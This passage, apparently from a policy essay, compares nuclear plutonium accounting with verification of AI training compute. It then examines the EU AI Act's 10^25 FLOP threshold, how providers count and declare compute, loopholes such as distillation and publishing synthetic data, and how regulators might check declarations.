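Here Φ is the total number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre, R₀ is the original ratio of boron-10 to boron-11, R is the measured ratio, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. A reactor simulation then converts Φ into an amount of plutonium.

*Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports a blind test of the method at Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales. The operator told the researchers how it had run the reactor but withheld its plutonium records. The researchers analysed 90 graphite samples, mainly using titanium instead of boron, and estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. The estimate differed from the records by only 0.3 per cent, though one close match may be partly luck. The standard error is about 190 kilograms, enough for nearly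 50 weapons at 4 kilograms each.

For a small reactor such as North Korea's, the same percentage is a much smaller amount of plutonium. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, Jung and Göttsche (2022) simulated the Yongbyon reactor with a hypothetical boron ratio of 0.04, compared with about 0.25 in nature. The estimate was 57 to 62 kilograms of plutonium if inspectors knew fairly well how much energy the fuel had released before its removal, and 51 to 62 if they knew this only roughly. These ranges correspond to relative uncertainties of 3.4 and 8.4 per cent and leave out several other sources of error. Even a physical measurement is therefore more precise when the operator has kept good records. Jung and Göttsche note that several states have lost or discarded theirs.

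Graphite can provide an upper limit on separated plutonium that the North Korean samples couldn't, because nobody can separate more plutonium from a reactor's fuel than the reactor made. But it doesn't show how much of that plutonium the operator separated, and it gives no information about other reactors. Researchers are also trying to learn more from reprocessing waste. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) develops a statistical method for inferring how a reactor irradiated its fuel from the isotopes left in the waste.

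All these methods require access. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that conventional methods provide information only at particular moments, well after production, and provided none in the North Korean case. It studies detectors that would monitor a running reactor through the antineutrinos it emits, with an accuracy of about 15 per cent for a given core. That is less precise than good graphite measurements, but the information would already exist when a state expelled its inspectors. Records that a developer commits during training have the same advantage.

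### Who should have to prove what

An AI agreement would need a rule for cases in which the evidence is incomplete. It could require the accuser to prove a breach. It could require the declarer to account for all its compute, and treat any unexplained gap as a breach. Or it could oblige the declarer to keep certain records and admit inspectors, and treat a failure to do so as a breach of procedure, whatever the missing evidence would have shown. The two nuclear cases would have come out differently under these rules:

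| Rule | North Korea, 1993 | South Africa, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser must prove a breach | Undeclared separation probably proved, a bomb's worth of plutonium not proved | No breach |
| The declarer must account for everything | Breach | Breach, because both plants had unexplained discrepancies |
| Refused access or missing required records is a breach of procedure | Breach | No breach on the published findings |

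If the accuser has to prove that a forbidden run happened, a developer can gain by deleting the evidence. Requiring the developer to account for everything removes that incentive, but under such a requirement South Africa would have been found non-compliant over what were probably poor measurements. The procedural rule gives a more sensible result in both cases. It resembles the approach of the IAEA's board in 1993, which found North Korea non-compliant for refusing access and reported separately that it could not verify the country's declaration.

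Baker and colleagues write that a Verifier could presume a substantive violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The North Korean case better supports the procedural version, because the board did not go as far as presuming a diversion in its formal finding.

When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps. The Verifier would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. It could then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, which would also give the Prover a reason to avoid careless discrepancies. Next, it could demand more intrusive checks, including direct inspection of code, and in extreme cases that the Prover switch off some or all of its computing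 clusters during the investigation. Switching them off would be expensive, and would stop a violation only on the clusters the Verifier knew about. The enforcing states could also impose partial penalties, so that a Prover could not escape punishment by splitting a large violation into many ambiguous ones.

### The case against reversing the burden

Honest parties lose records. According to Wood and colleagues, the US government's declaration of its plutonium production lists 2.8 tonnes as unaccounted for, compared with 90.5 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium produced. AI developers may delete checkpoints just to save storage. An agreement could reduce this problem by listing the records developers must keep and applying only to future runs, since it would be unfair to punish a developer for discarding files before anyone had asked for them.

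Refusing access can also protect legitimate secrets. North Korea's safeguards agreement required the IAEA to protect industrial secrets, to ask for the minimum information necessary, and to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises on request. The agency offered to discuss similar arrangements for the two disputed sites, but rejected the argument that calling a site military exempted it from inspection. In South Africa, the inspectors recommended destroying the remaining weapons drawings, and destroying the archive records after three months, to keep weapon designs from spreading. An AI agreement that let inspectors read training code would raise the same conflict between inspection and secrecy, so it should offer a way to inspect without exposing the code before it counts a refusal as a breach.

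Missing records can also cause false alarms. Blix told the Security Council that errors in states' declarations were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 developers have secretly carried out a forbidden training run, and that records are missing for 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the honest developers. Then 16 cheats and 98 honest developers would have missing records, and a Verifier who took missing records as proof of a forbidden run would be wrong about six times out of seven. If the rules required developers to keep those records, all 114 would have broken them, and it would be fair to penalise them modestly for that but not for secret training.

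A modest penalty may not deter a state determined to hide a forbidden training run. Repeated refusals, or a refusal combined with other evidence such as unexplained chip use, would therefore need heavier consequences. North Korea's refusal looked much worse because the samples had already contradicted its declaration and someone had disguised the sites.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear inspectors rely on material that is hard to get rid of. Separating plutonium leaves large volumes of waste, and americium builds up in the plutonium until someone separates it again, so inspectors can use the americium to estimate when the plutonium was last separated. A developer can delete a model and its checkpoints without leaving comparable residue, and can change the dates on any files that remain. Inspectors could date a model in a similar way only if an outsider had been given a fingerprint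 of it at the time.

Copying also makes AI harder to inspect. Inspectors in South Africa could check that the weapons uranium had come back, because the same uranium could not be in two places. A developer, however, can hand over a model's weights and keep a perfect copy.

Computation also leaves no product to weigh, since a finished model does not store the operations that produced it. The uranium balance works because the atoms that go into a plant have to end up somewhere.

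Baker and colleagues propose accounting for chips because high-end chips are fairly specialised and take up far more physical space than data or algorithms. Inspectors can count chips much as they count reactors. But chips have no known equivalent of reactor graphite, so an inspector who arrives after training can see how much computing a cluster could have done but needs records to find out how much it did.

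## The European Union's training compute threshold

In the European Union, a company's legal duties depend partly on how much computation it used to train its AI model. Under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, calculates this figure itself.

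The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. A systemic risk is one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect the EU, for example by harming public health or security.

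Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and most must also document the model. If a model is above the 10²⁵ threshold, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

### Notification and how to contest it

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A provider may therefore have to notify before there are any weights to inspect. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, the provider has to keep tracking its compute throughout the model's development, because later training adds to the total. In the notification, the provider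 gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how it reached that figure.

A provider can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception. It might use benchmark results to show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, and the Commission advises it to add details such as the architecture and the number of training examples. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that the risk is absent. The extra duties continue while the Commission decides. Even after the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be misleading.

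### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the start of enforcement by the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models. The office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and request changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

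The Commission first used these powers to question leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. Neither account mentions questions about training compute.

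The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone and simplify rules for other kinds of AI. Its recitals, which give the reasons for the amendments, mention no change to the 10²⁵ threshold or the duty to notify.

The amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. Inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff, and the AI Office can order the company to keep relevant data. These powers cover systems, not the underlying models as such. They also would not let inspectors enter a data centre outside the EU, where a provider may have trained its model.

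### What a provider has to count

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if some of that data is discarded. For example, if a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

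A provider that merges several models, or starts from existing weights, adds the compute used to train those weights. But it can leave out the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation. The Commission's total therefore resembles lineage compute for inherited weights and marginal compute for distillation. The provider can also leave out safety testing, exploratory research, the training of reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning) and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

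The exemption for teachers covers even those a provider trained itself, though Casper and colleagues would have counted them. A developer could train a very large teacher, keep it private and release only a student. The teacher might still fall under the Act, because the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether producing a student is such a process.

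### An invented distilled model

Suppose a provider trains a dense student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, starting from random weights. Of these tokens, 4 trillion are private synthetic text. The provider generated 8 trillion tokens of this text with a dense teacher model of 200 billion parameters and kept half. Another company had trained the teacher on 20 trillion tokens.

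Training the student: 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Generating the text: 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the teacher: 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Method of counting | Total (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal compute | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| The Commission's rules | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Lineage compute | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Above |

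The provider would not have to notify, although the student learned from a model trained with more than twice the threshold compute. If the student had started from the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission's total would be 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider would have to notify.

The provider could also lower its total by publishing the synthetic text. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. On a plain reading of that exemption, the total would drop to 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any change to the model.

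### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The European Commission notes that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify. If a qualifying modification is made to a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version has systemic risk too.

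This rule appears to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another company trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original amount, so it does not become a provider. The first company's total is below 10²⁵, so neither would have to notify. But the one-third limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider.

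Under the rule, a developer's legal duties can also depend on whether it built its model from another one. If Huawei had upcycled Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen with only 1 trillion tokens, it would have used about 6 per cent of the compute used to train Qwen, and would normally count as a modifier with no provider duties. If it had trained on the full 13 trillion tokens, the figure would have been about 80 per cent, and Huawei would have been a provider whether or not it had copied Qwen's weights.

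### Estimation methods and the error margin

Providers can estimate their compute in any way they like. The European Commission describes two common methods. The first uses the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

The second counts the operations from the model's design, which for many large dense language models reduces to the 6ND rule.

The hardware method's estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 23 per cent implied by Upstage's declared training speed for Solar Open 100B, the same hours would give 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

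The estimate has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on the other side of the threshold and still be within the permitted error. The invented student is in this range.

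Some margin of error is unavoidable because providers must estimate compute before training. After training, the provider should know the token count and chip-hours much more precisely, so the Commission could reasonably require a narrower margin for the final figure.

### How regulators might check the figures

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study by outside experts on how the threshold could work. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat false declarations and undeclared runs as separate problems. To check a declared figure, they suggest that regulators compare a hardware estimate with one based on the model's parameters, or get usage data from the cloud company that supplied the chips. To find undeclared runs, they suggest four methods:

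- Cloud companies could have to identify customers that use very large amounts of compute.
- Regulators could keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners.
- Regulators could estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores.
- Employees could report violations through protected channels.

None of these methods involves examining the finished weights. Estimating compute from benchmark scores comes closest, but it only requires running the model, and the results are imprecise.

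Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, whereas the Commission lets them choose one. Comparing the two would expose careless errors and inconsistent lies, but not a provider that understated both its training tokens and its chip-hours by 40 per cent, because the two estimates would still agree.

Data from a cloud company would be much stronger evidence, since the model's provider does not control it. But Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain it, and cloud companies may resist to protect their customers' secrets. If a provider trains on its own chips, regulators have no cloud company to ask. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

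They also recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would give staff more time to check each declaration. However, providers could then use up to ten times as much compute as now without notifying regulators, and models just below the new threshold would become steadily more capable as training methods improve.

### How far the law relies on declarations

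At present the threshold depends almost entirely on what providers declare. The provider chooses the method, supplies the numbers and judges its own margin of error. The AI Office can demand the supporting documents, but these are also written by the provider. The European Commission's guidelines don't require providers to submit hashes of their records during training or to let anyone repeat part of a run.

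Trusting developers' declarations is easier to defend here than in a treaty that banned large runs, because passing 10²⁵ FLOP is legal and mainly leads to more safety work, some of which the largest developers already do. A company just above the threshold has more reason than they do to understate its compute, because it could avoid those duties by doing so.

In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, according to Uuk. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The AI Office may lack the staff for either, since its AI safety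 unit has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

### Using the weights to challenge a low figure

Suppose a provider declares that it trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In fact it used 17 trillion tokens, or 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office could confirm the parameter count from the weights, but not the number of tokens.

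Measuring how well the model predicts text would not show whether the provider used the extra 7 trillion tokens. By the scaling formula used earlier for Solar Open 100B, they would lower the loss by only about 0.006, which is within the variation between random seeds. Even if the provider had used 100 trillion tokens, ten times the declared number, the loss would differ by only about 0.02, and a different learning-rate schedule can change it by more than that.

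Benchmark scores would not help much either. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But efficiency varies so widely between models that a provider reporting only half its compute could plausibly attribute its model's high scores to better methods. An unusually high score could justify a request for records, but would be weak evidence of a false declaration.

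The weights are more useful if the provider has hidden a parent model. Suppose it declares 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training from random weights, but an independence test links its model to an older open model that took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the Commission's rules, the total would then be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The AI Office would still have to trust the older model's declared compute. The provider must also count the compute it used to generate private synthetic text, but the weights don't reliably show how much text it generated.

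The AI Office can also act without proving how much compute the provider used. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and testing the finished model can provide evidence of this. The Commission can make the designation on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

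If the Commission can show that a provider passed 10²⁵ FLOP and failed to notify it, the duties date back to when the provider crossed the threshold, and the Commission can also fine the provider. Testing the finished model can bring it under the stricter rules from then on, but penalising a provider for hiding extra training tokens would require chip records, internal documents or testimony from staff.
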